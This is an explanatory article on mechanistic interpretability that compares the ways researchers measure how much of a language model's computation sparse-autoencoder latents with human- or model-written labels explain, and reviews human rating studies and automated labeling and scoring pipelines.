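# How much of a neural network's computation can be explained by features that people can name

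## What does it mean to explain a share of a model's computation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Developers design the training process, but training sets the numbers inside the network, and developers almost never know what mechanisms those numbers form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for understanding a network: knowing its mechanisms should let a person predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

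Researchers often explain a network's computation by splitting its internal activity into small units and giving each unit a short description in plain language, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Papers usually report how much of the network the described units account for as a percentage. These percentages can differ even for the same network and the same set of units, because they are percentages of different quantities.

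### Tokens, layers and loss

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward part, the MLP block, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds to it.

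An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one place for one token. In the residual stream, this list is a few hundred numbers long in a small model and can be tens of thousands long in a large one. It is longer inside an MLP block, which typically has four times as many hidden units, or neurons, as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers, which all share the stream as a channel, outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

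After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every token that could come next. Cross-entropy loss measures how good those probabilities are, and lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over every position in a large body of text. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among about seven tokens, because $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$.

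### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to label, even though neurons seem like the obvious units to choose. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and these directions overlap.

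*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example of representing three colors with two numbers. Red, green and blue point in three directions on a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only red is on, a readout along the red direction gives 1, and readouts along green and blue give −0.5 each. Setting negative readings to zero removes this interference, so the three colors fit into two numbers. But when red and green are on together, both read 0.5 instead of 1, and the scheme starts to fail. It works well only for sparse concepts, meaning that few are present at once.

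*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this kind of packing in small trained networks, but warned that it was very unclear what would generalize to real ones. The step that zeroes out negative readings matters a great deal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two features squeezed into a single dimension. As the features get rarer, a decoder with this step recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

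### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and labels

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock from a big sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small two-layer network that does this. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) write out in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for such networks, an encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

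$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU is the cutoff from the color example: it sets negative numbers to zero. The weights $W$ and offsets $b$ come from training. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. It has an activation on every token, zero on most of them, and it has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the fixed direction that it adds to the rebuilt activation when it is on. The whole collection is the dictionary. Training minimizes, on average over many tokens,

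$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most of the activations to exactly zero. Developers hold the decoder directions at length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. The average number of latents active on a token is called L0. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses one of many variants, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty.

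These dictionaries can be very large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest had about 34 million latents. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

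A transcoder has the same parts and sparsity penalty as an SAE and differs only in being trained to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that it can therefore replace the block when researchers trace how one latent affects another.

Many papers call dictionary entries "features", but that word has several meanings in the field, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. The term "latent" has the advantage of leaving open whether an entry corresponds to any concept, which labeling is supposed to determine. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used an automated labeling procedure. A language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a label. It then predicts the latent's activations on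 other passages from the label alone, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is the label's score. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. The procedure does not set a minimum score for a latent to count as labeled, so researchers have to choose one. Such a label also describes only what activates a latent, so the latent's effect on the model's output has to be investigated separately.

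### Five fractions

"How much is explained" can mean at least five different fractions. Two of them only require counting latents. The dictionary share is the fraction of all latents in the dictionary that have labels. The active share is the fraction of latents active at a given token that have labels.

Variance explained is about size instead. It starts from the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the squared reconstruction error with the error one would make by always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

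$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) defines FVU equivalently as $1 - R^2$. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, with the variance of the error in the numerator, which does not penalize a reconstruction for being off by the same constant on every token. Most papers calculate FVU for the full dictionary. Calculating it with only the labeled latents in $\hat{x}$ comes closer to measuring what people can name.

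Loss recovered asks what happens to the model's predictions. Researchers run the model with $\hat{x}$ inserted in place of $x$, measure the loss, and place it on a scale between the intact model and a model in which the activation at that site is all zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{inserted}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

A dictionary that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100% (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

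The causal share is measured on a circuit, a graph of how the model arrived at one particular output. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the graph for a prompt contains the active latents, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which represent what the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The strength of a link from a latent is the latent's activation multiplied by a weight, which depends on how strongly the latent's direction affects the node at the other end. The causal share is the fraction of the total influence on the output that runs through latents or, on a stricter reading, only through labeled latents. Published circuit scores differ in whether they add up paths or links.

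A hypothetical dictionary has 10,000 latents, 8,000 of them labeled. On an average token, 50 latents fire, and 30 of those are labeled. The labeled latents alone explain 50% of the variance. The intact model's loss is 2.0. The loss rises to 2.6 when the model runs on the labeled latents alone, and to 10.0 when the activation is zeroed.

| Fraction | Calculation | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary share | 8,000 / 10,000 latents | 80% |
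| Active share | 30 / 50 latents | 60% |
| Variance explained | 1 − FVU, labeled latents only | 50% |
| Loss recovered | (10.0 − 2.6) / (10.0 − 2.0) | 92.5% |
| Causal share | influence through labeled latents / all influence, for one prompt | undetermined |

All of the figures describe one dictionary on one model, and a press release could choose any of them.

The dictionary share (80%) is higher than the active share (60%) because the unlabeled latents fire more often. If 8,000 labeled latents supply 30 activations per token, each fires on about 0.4% of tokens on average. The 2,000 unlabeled latents supply 20, so each fires on an average of 1% of tokens. In an extreme version of this example, 20 of the unlabeled latents fire on every token and the other 1,980 are dead. Deleting the dead latents would raise the dictionary share from 80% to 99.8%, even though the model, the reconstruction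 and the 60% active share would stay the same. Dead latents also affect the dictionary share in practice. Two thirds of the latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were dead, so even labeling every live one would have given a dictionary share of only about 35%.

Counting active latents ignores how much each one contributes. Thirty weakly active latents can contribute less to the reconstruction than one strongly active latent, so an active share of 60% is compatible with almost any figure for variance explained. In the example, half of the variance is missing, partly because the unlabeled latents are left out and partly because even the full dictionary leaves some variance unexplained. If the full dictionary explained 80%, the unlabeled latents would account for 30 points of the missing variance and reconstruction error for the other 20. Better labeling could in principle recover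 the 30 points, but it would not reduce the reconstruction error.

Loss recovered is 92.5% even though half of the variance is gone, mostly because the baseline is so bad. A loss of 10.0 corresponds to an even choice among some 22,000 tokens, which is close to guessing with no information about the text. Almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. With only the labeled latents, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to an even choice among 13 tokens, up from 7 for the intact model, and the typical probability it gives to the correct next token has dropped by 45%. Some researchers use the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros. If that gave a loss of 5.0, loss recovered would be 80% for the same dictionary and the same predictions. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two baselines, and Gao and colleagues prefer to estimate how much training compute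 would produce a model with the same loss.

The causal share can't be calculated from the other four figures, because it depends on the weights between the latent and the output. It also varies by prompt. Suppose a labeled latent has an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 toward the output, while an unlabeled latent has an activation of 2 and a weight of 2. The labeled latent's contribution to the activation is 25 times larger in squared length, which is how variance is measured. But its influence on the output is 1, compared with 4 for the unlabeled latent.

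This happens in real models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who isolated a small component of the activation pattern for a concept, built from directions that make particular tokens more likely. The component held a median of 6 to 7% of the pattern's variance. When the experimenters swapped it for the matching component of another concept, that concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the pattern, which held most of the variance, had this effect in only 5%. The experiment used proprietary models and has no known replication, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution. Conversely, Braun and colleagues (2024), also covered in the survey, found that the direction with the most variance at one site in a model had no function that they could detect after the first token of the text. An ordinary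 SAE had used 593 latents to represent that direction. Labeling all 593 would have raised the dictionary share and the variance explained, but revealed almost nothing about the model's behavior.

A dictionary can reconstruct a model's activations perfectly without giving any insight into how the model represents anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could do this by storing each activation as its own entry. Its variance explained and loss recovered would both be 100%.

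### Three readings of the unnamed remainder

Whichever fraction one picks, it leaves an unnamed remainder, made up of unlabeled latents, latents whose labels are wrong or too vague to be useful, and reconstruction error. People have three broad ideas about what this remainder is, and each leads to different expectations.

The unexplained remainder may be an artifact of the method. Some known defects in dictionary training can leave a remainder even where the model's computation is easy to explain. The sparsity penalty, for example, makes latents' values too low. In the simplest case, given by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, there is one latent whose true value is 1, with $\lambda = 1$. Training minimizes $(1-z)^2 + z$, and the minimum is at $z = 1/2$, so half of a perfectly understood quantity ends up in the reconstruction error. Training defects can also make labels less accurate. A latent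 for words that begin with S may fail to activate on a few arbitrary S-words because other latents activate on them instead, so the label "begins with S" is slightly wrong because of the dictionary rather than the model. If the remainder is mostly of this kind, it should change when researchers change the dictionary's size, training penalty or random starting point while the model stays the same. What a better dictionary recovers should also be easy to name.

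The activity that a dictionary leaves unexplained may be noise, meaning it varies from token to token without carrying anything the model uses. Gao and colleagues fit their error curves much better when they assumed a floor below which the error would not fall however many latents they added, and they suggest unstructured noise as one possible cause. If the unexplained activity is noise, larger dictionaries should stop helping at some point, any latents that form on it should have no consistent pattern, and replacing it with random numbers of the same size and spread should barely change the loss. But a floor alone is weak evidence of noise, because dense structure, with many parts active at the same time, also fits a sparse dictionary poorly and could leave a similar floor.

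The unexplained share may instead be real structure for which people have no name. Sharkey and colleagues note that some networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do, so the networks presumably represent something that people do not know. They also cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network had learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Before that, anyone who tried to match the network's units to ordinary arithmetic concepts would have reported a large unexplained share. Structure of this sort should reappear in dictionaries that different teams train separately, and interfering with it should systematically change the model's output.

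A better dictionary should shrink the remainder if the remainder is an artifact, and may well shrink it if the remainder is unfamiliar structure. Ordinary labels should fit the latents that the better dictionary adds in the case of an artifact, whereas latents for unfamiliar structure would fire consistently and affect the output but still be hard to describe. The remainder could also be a mixture. In the invented dictionary, the 20 unlabeled latents active on each token could be unfamiliar structure while most of the reconstruction error is noise.

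## What share of dictionary latents can human raters name?

In small studies, people have found a clear pattern in roughly a third to a half of the latents they looked at, and sometimes more. The share depends on how strict the test is and on which latents the researchers exclude beforehand.

In most of these studies, researchers draw latents at random from a dictionary, run a large body of text through the model, and record where and how strongly each latent activates. They show a rater passages with the active tokens highlighted, ideally from a range of activation strengths rather than only the strongest. Some studies also show which next tokens the latent makes more likely. The rater tries to write a label that fits the passages, then judges whether the latent has a clear meaning by answering yes, maybe or no. In a blinded study, the rater does not know which dictionary a latent came from.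 The nameable share is the number of yes answers divided by the number of latents rated.

### Rubric scores for latents and neurons

An Anthropic team ran an early study of this kind in 2023 on a one-layer transformer, whose MLP block had 512 neurons, using a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which, and scored each unit out of 14 rather than giving a yes or a no. A unit could get up to 3 points for the rater's confidence in its label, up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit the label, up to 3 for how well the unit's effects on the next token fit the label, and up to 3 for how specific the label was. If some of the effects did not fit, the unit could regain 1 point when there was a clear gap in size between those that fit and those that did not.

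Earlier work had judged units mainly by the passages that activated them most. The team distrusted this method because many neurons that seem to have a single meaning in those passages turn out to have several at lower activations. They divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and scored intervals separately. This was slow, and the rater scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons.

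The median latent interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The team regarded a unit as quite interpretable if it scored above 8, a threshold they called very subjective, so at least half of the latent intervals met that standard. Stronger intervals fit their labels better than weaker ones, however, so it does not follow that half of the latents had a label that worked at every strength.

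Templeton and colleagues also found this gap between latents and neurons in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

### Yes, maybe and no

Two studies from 2024 used the simpler answers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues built a gated SAE, which computes whether a latent is active separately from how active it is, and tested whether its latents were as easy to interpret as those of a standard SAE. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B, both open models. The latents came in random order, without labels showing which dictionary they came from. (Because of a bug, the ratings for Gemma's attention layers were collected separately, so raters knew which latents came from those layers.) Raters decided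 whether some explanation fit the latent's behavior, particularly on the passages that activated it most.

On a scale where "no" counts as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, the gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than the standard ones, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that the gated latents were at least comparable.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar study on Gemma 2 9B, which tested the JumpReLU SAE, a dictionary that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. The study compared it with two other kinds of dictionary at three layers, three sites per layer and three levels of L0 (about 20, 75 and 150), making 81 dictionaries in all. Five raters each judged one latent from every dictionary, giving 405 ratings. This time the raters saw passages from the full range of activation strengths and judged whether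 the latent was mostly monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one thing. The proportions of yes, maybe and no answers were similar for all three kinds of dictionary.

Both studies compared kinds of dictionary, and their conclusions are about which kind does better rather than the share of latents that raters marked "yes". An overall share would also be hard to interpret, because each study sampled latents from dozens of dictionaries with very different settings.

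### Recognizing a pattern without naming it

A rater may be able to see what a latent responds to without being able to put it into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore used a test that needs no label. A person sees five short passages and has to pick out the intruder, which does not activate the latent at all. The other four activate it at about the same strength. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

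The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from four dictionaries trained on the small language model SmolLM2 135M, answering about 10 to 20 questions per latent. They averaged 65% accuracy overall and 78% on the passages with the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30%, which is close to guessing, for one in seven.

These figures are precise enough to allow a rough margin of error. If a share $\hat p$ comes from $n$ randomly drawn latents, the usual approximate 95% interval is

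$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With only 56 latents, the margin of error is wide. The share that people could clearly recognize was a third, but it could be anywhere from about 21% to 46%. The share that people could barely tell apart from other text was one in seven, with a range of about 5% to 23%. The test therefore supports the claim that clearly recognizable latents are common in these dictionaries and that barely recognizable ones are a minority, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the clearly recognizable share is a quarter or two fifths.

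The JumpReLU study is larger, but it has the same problem when its sample is divided into smaller groups. With 405 ratings and a share near 50%, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. Each kind of dictionary got 135 ratings, so two kinds would have to differ by about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. Each individual dictionary got only five ratings. If raters said yes to three of those five latents, an exact 95% interval would run from 15% to 95%.

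The formula also covers only the error from sampling latents. Scores for individual latents are uncertain too. With 15 questions per latent, a latent on which a person's true accuracy is 70% would still score above 80% about one time in eight. Raters may also have different standards. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found weak evidence of this in the gated study, but some raters had seen more Pythia latents and others more Gemma latents, which makes the raters harder to compare. Two people who took Paulo and Belrose's test agreed well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 40 latents, though each latent had only three to five questions. The intruder questions probably helped them agree because, unlike "is this interpretable?", they have a right answer.

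### Latents that matter for a particular output

All of these studies drew latents at random. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also collected ratings for the 30 latents with the largest estimated effect on the output of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, in each of two tasks. One task was to make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". The other was to tell professors from nurses in short biographies.

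The raters, whom the paper calls crowdworkers, were machine learning researchers the team recruited from a Slack channel. For each latent, raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the next-token probabilities that changed most when it was switched off, and a series of passages. They then wrote a label and scored the latent's interpretability from 0 to 100. For comparison, they did the same for single coordinates of the model's activations, which the paper calls neurons.

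| Average score (0 to 100) | Random sample | Verb agreement | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |
| Single coordinates | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |

The average score of 52.8 for random latents doesn't give the share that raters could name. About half of the latents could have been perfectly clear and the rest almost meaningless, or all of them could have been moderately clear.

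The higher scores for latents with large effects do show how a share weighted by importance can exceed a plain count. Let $n_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ has a good label and 0 if it does not, and let $w_i$ be the latent's importance, such as the size of its effect on the output. With a bar for the average over all latents, the weighted share is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i n_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \bar n + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,n)}{\bar w}$$

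The first term on the right is the plain share. The second is positive when latents with good labels are more important on average than the rest. If half of the latents have good labels and these are on average three times as important as the rest, the weighted share is 75%.

The same may not hold for everything a model does, because researchers choose tasks they understand, and the latents that matter for those tasks are likely to match concepts people already have. Scores also differed considerably between the two tasks. Many of the important latents in the biography task detect gendered pronouns or names, which are among the easiest patterns to label. Verb agreement depends on grammatical number, and Marks and colleagues noticed that their raters often named a topic, such as politics, when the real pattern was grammatical, such as plural nouns. Some of the gap between 62.3 and 81.5 may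 therefore come from raters missing grammatical patterns rather than from the latents themselves.

### What the share is a share of

A dead latent has no activating text to show, so nobody can rate it. The dictionary share therefore cannot exceed the share of latents that are live, which varies widely between dictionaries. That limit was about 35% in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary and about 98% in their smallest, which had 1 million latents. Yet labeling every live latent would take almost 12 million labels in the largest dictionary and only about 1 million in the smallest. Among the dictionaries in the gated study, the live share ranged from about 1% to almost 100%.

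Researchers also define dead latents differently. Marks and colleagues call a latent alive if it activates at least once in a batch of 512 tokens, and by this measure 12% to 45% of the latents in their dictionaries were alive. *Jumping Ahead* counts a latent as dead if it activates on fewer than one in 10 million tokens. A latent that fires once every 100,000 tokens would almost certainly be dead by the first definition, but it would be alive by the second.

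Very rare latents are hard to rate even if they are alive. A latent that fires on one token in a million yields about ten passages from a sample of 10 million tokens, which is hardly enough to show a rater several activation strengths. The Anthropic team in 2023 set aside 168 dead latents and another 292 that were active less than once in a million tokens, together 11% of the dictionary. They reported informally that almost none of the very rare ones were interpretable and suspected that dictionary training had created them. Leaving such latents out makes sense for judging the model, but it raises the share that raters can name. The team also found rarer latents as they trained larger dictionaries, so a strict cutoff may exclude some real but uncommon concepts.

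An invented study shows how much these choices can matter. A dictionary has 10,000 latents, of which 2,000 are dead and 1,000 are too rare to rate. Raters judge 200 of the remaining 7,000 and answer yes for 120, maybe for 40 and no for 40. If every latent that nobody could rate counts as unnamed, the same 200 answers give these shares:

| Share of | Maybe counts as no | Maybe counts as half | Maybe counts as yes |
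|---|---|---|---|
| Latents that raters could judge (7,000) | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Live latents (8,000) | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| All latents (10,000) | 42% | 49% | 56% |

The 60% has a sampling error of about 7 points either way, while the shares in the table span 38 points. When two published shares differ, it makes sense to check the denominator and how "maybe" was counted before looking for a deeper reason.

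Latents that fire very often are at the other extreme, and a random sample will usually miss them. In the JumpReLU study *Jumping Ahead*, fewer than 0.06% of the latents in dictionaries of about 131,000 were active on more than 10% of tokens. A random draw of 405 latents would probably include none of these. A dictionary at that limit would have about 79 of them, and together they would supply at least 8 of the active latents on an average token. *Jumping Ahead* also describes them as less interpretable than other latents, which makes the share that raters can name lower among active latents than across the whole dictionary.

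### Two ways for a rater to be wrong

A rater may give a single name to a latent that has several meanings. This risk is greatest when the rater bases the name on the passages that activate the latent most strongly, because those can be a small and unusual part of what it responds to. *Jumping Ahead* showed raters passages from the whole range of activation strengths, so it guarded against this more than the gated study did.

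*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the paper by Templeton and colleagues, argues that evenly spaced activation intervals hide how rare strong activations are, and suggests printing the fraction of activations in each interval. If 90% of a latent's activations fall in the lowest tenth of its range, a display with equally many passages from ten equal intervals would take 90% of its passages from the strongest 10% of activations. Paulo and Belrose avoid this by using deciles, each of which contains a tenth of the activations.

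Templeton and colleagues reasonably reply that the strongest activations have the most impact on the model's behavior. They also find that weak activations are often related to the label. For example, their latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responds weakly to similar bridges and to other San Francisco landmarks. The label is too narrow for those passages, but not badly misleading. A bridge label would be much more misleading for a latent that responded strongly to bridges and weakly to tax law, but a rater who saw only the top passages could not tell the two cases apart.

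The intruder test has a similar gap. All four activating passages in a question come from the same decile of activation strength, so a latent could score well even if it had one consistent meaning at high strength and another at low strength. Strong and weak activations do often seem to differ. Paulo and Belrose had a language model look for a passage from a latent's lowest decile among four from its highest, and it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This could reflect different meanings or different degrees of the same one.

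A form with only one box for a label can also lead raters to name a single meaning for a latent that has several. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) criticizes automated labeling methods for similarly assuming that each neuron encodes only one concept.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real pattern, as the raters did when they wrote down topics and overlooked grammar. This makes the nameable share too low, or fills it with labels that are too vague. For example, three latents in the 2023 dictionary fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. They then found that it fired on base64 that encodes readable text.

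A rater working through a few hundred latents would have been unlikely to decode the strings. The rater would probably have written "base64" or answered no, and after a no, a latent with a simple rule would have counted as unnamed. The intruder test would not have helped much either. Most intruders would have been ordinary text, which the rater could have picked out every time without learning what set this latent apart from the other two.

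## How does the share change when language models write and score the labels?

Human raters judge at most a few hundred latents in a study, but a dictionary can have millions. Researchers therefore use language models as explainers, which write the labels, and as scorers, which test them. An explainer will write something about almost any latent, so a label alone is little evidence that the latent has been explained. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 (94%) came with labels. They had a language model rewrite the labels that mattered most for some of their comparisons, because some of the existing ones were bad.

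The share of labels that pass a test is more informative. In one set of latents that researchers have tested in detail, about three quarters of the labels pass with a lenient pass mark and about one quarter with a strict one.

### From passages to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the two pipelines that dominate current practice, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The pipeline first runs the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent activates and how strongly. For each latent, a language model called the explainer then reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed underneath, and writes a short description. A scorer receives the description and other passages, and predicts which of them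 activate the latent. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer, writing the labels cost about $200 per million latents.

The choice of text affects which latents the explainer can label well. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of latents never activated on the web sample, so the explainer had no examples to work from. On text closer to the dictionaries' training data, only 1% never activated. The passages are also only 32 tokens long, so a latent that tracks something across several paragraphs will look arbitrary, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such latents badly.

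### Simulation scoring

The other dominant pipeline comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI, who used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2. They introduced simulation scoring, in which a scorer uses the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for uninformative ones. The project's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had labels scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

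Cunningham and colleagues applied the same method to dictionary latents. GPT-4 wrote each label from five 64-token fragments, drawn from the 20 that activated the latent most. GPT-3.5 then predicted activations on ten more fragments, five with strong activations and five random. This mixture, called top-and-random scoring, could make the test too easy, because the scorer gets much of the correlation just by telling strongly activating fragments from weakly activating ones. Scores fell significantly on random fragments alone. The latents still consistently scored higher than alternatives such as random directions and single coordinates of the activations, especially in early layers.

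Random-only scores are likely to be lower than the true correlation, and top-and-random scores are likely to be higher. Ten random fragments contain only 640 tokens, and for all but the most common latents, a sample that small will probably include no strong activations. In the top-and-random test, strong activations are much more common than in ordinary text. Random fragments would be the better test if there were enough of them.

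### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly distinguish text that activates a latent from text that doesn't. Latents are off on almost all tokens, so predicting whether one is on or off captures most of its variance. In their detection test, the scorer reads the label and five passages at a time, then marks each whole passage 1 (activating) or 0 (not activating). For a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski should get a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* should get a 0. The score is the fraction of correct answers.

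As an invented example, suppose a scorer tests a label on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that do not:

| | Scorer answers 1 | Scorer answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent is active | 60 | 40 |
| Latent is inactive | 10 | 90 |

The scorer is right 150 times out of 200, so the detection score is 0.75, close to the median in Paulo and colleagues' experiments. Guessing would give 0.5. The scorer would do much worse at using the label to find activating passages in ordinary text, where they are rare. If one passage in 1,000 activates the latent, then 100,000 passages contain 100 that do. At the same error rates, the scorer would pick out 60 of these along with 9,990 others, so more than 99% of the passages it chose would be wrong. A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but its score doesn't reflect this problem.

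In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. Fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent with a label for verbs that connect a subject to further details, which scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could easily recognize a marked "is" as a linking verb, but so many passages contain linking verbs that the label was useless for choosing among whole passages. Another latent, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which requires the scorer to predict which parts of the address activate the latent.

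Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of how well 81 labels fit particular passages, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But a scorer could also do well without using the label if the layout of a test gave the answers away. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about such shortcuts in the data for automated tests. Labels assigned at random scored only 0.51 on fuzzing, so Paulo and colleagues' scorer probably didn't rely on these shortcuts much.

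### The SAEBench score

Karvonen and colleagues use a version of detection in SAEBench. The scorer, GPT-4o mini, judges 14 sequences per latent: ten random ones, two with the strongest activations, and two sampled with more weight on stronger activations. The score is again the fraction of correct answers.

Most latents are so rare that none of the ten random sequences will activate them. A scorer that answered "inactive" every time would then get 10 out of 14 right, or 71%. A SAEBench score of 0.75 is therefore much less impressive than a detection score of 0.75 on a balanced test, even though both are accuracies. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) avoids this problem by combining the fraction of active passages that the scorer accepts, $r^+$, with the fraction of inactive ones that it rejects, $r^-$:

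$$I = \frac{2\,r^+\,r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

Answering "inactive" every time gives $r^+ = 0$ and a score of zero. The invented label in the table, with fractions of 0.6 and 0.9, would score 0.72.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* that SAEBench scores are also only weakly related to how well latents steer a model's output.

### How the pass mark and the explainer change the share

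The pass mark can change the share a great deal. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries had simulation scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. A pass mark of 0.5 would leave three of the five unlabeled, and a pass mark of 0.1 would leave one.

Paulo and colleagues compared labels from different explainers on more than 500 latents. People were among the explainers and labeled 100 of these latents. The table shows the detection scores, all from the same scorer.

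| Who wrote the labels | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Nobody (labels assigned at random) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The share of latents that count as labeled depends on the pass mark. With labels from Llama 3.1 70B, a pass mark of 0.63 leaves a quarter of the latents unlabeled, 0.74 leaves half, and 0.85 leaves three quarters. A pass mark much lower than 0.63 would be hard to defend, because a quarter of the randomly assigned labels score at least 0.58.

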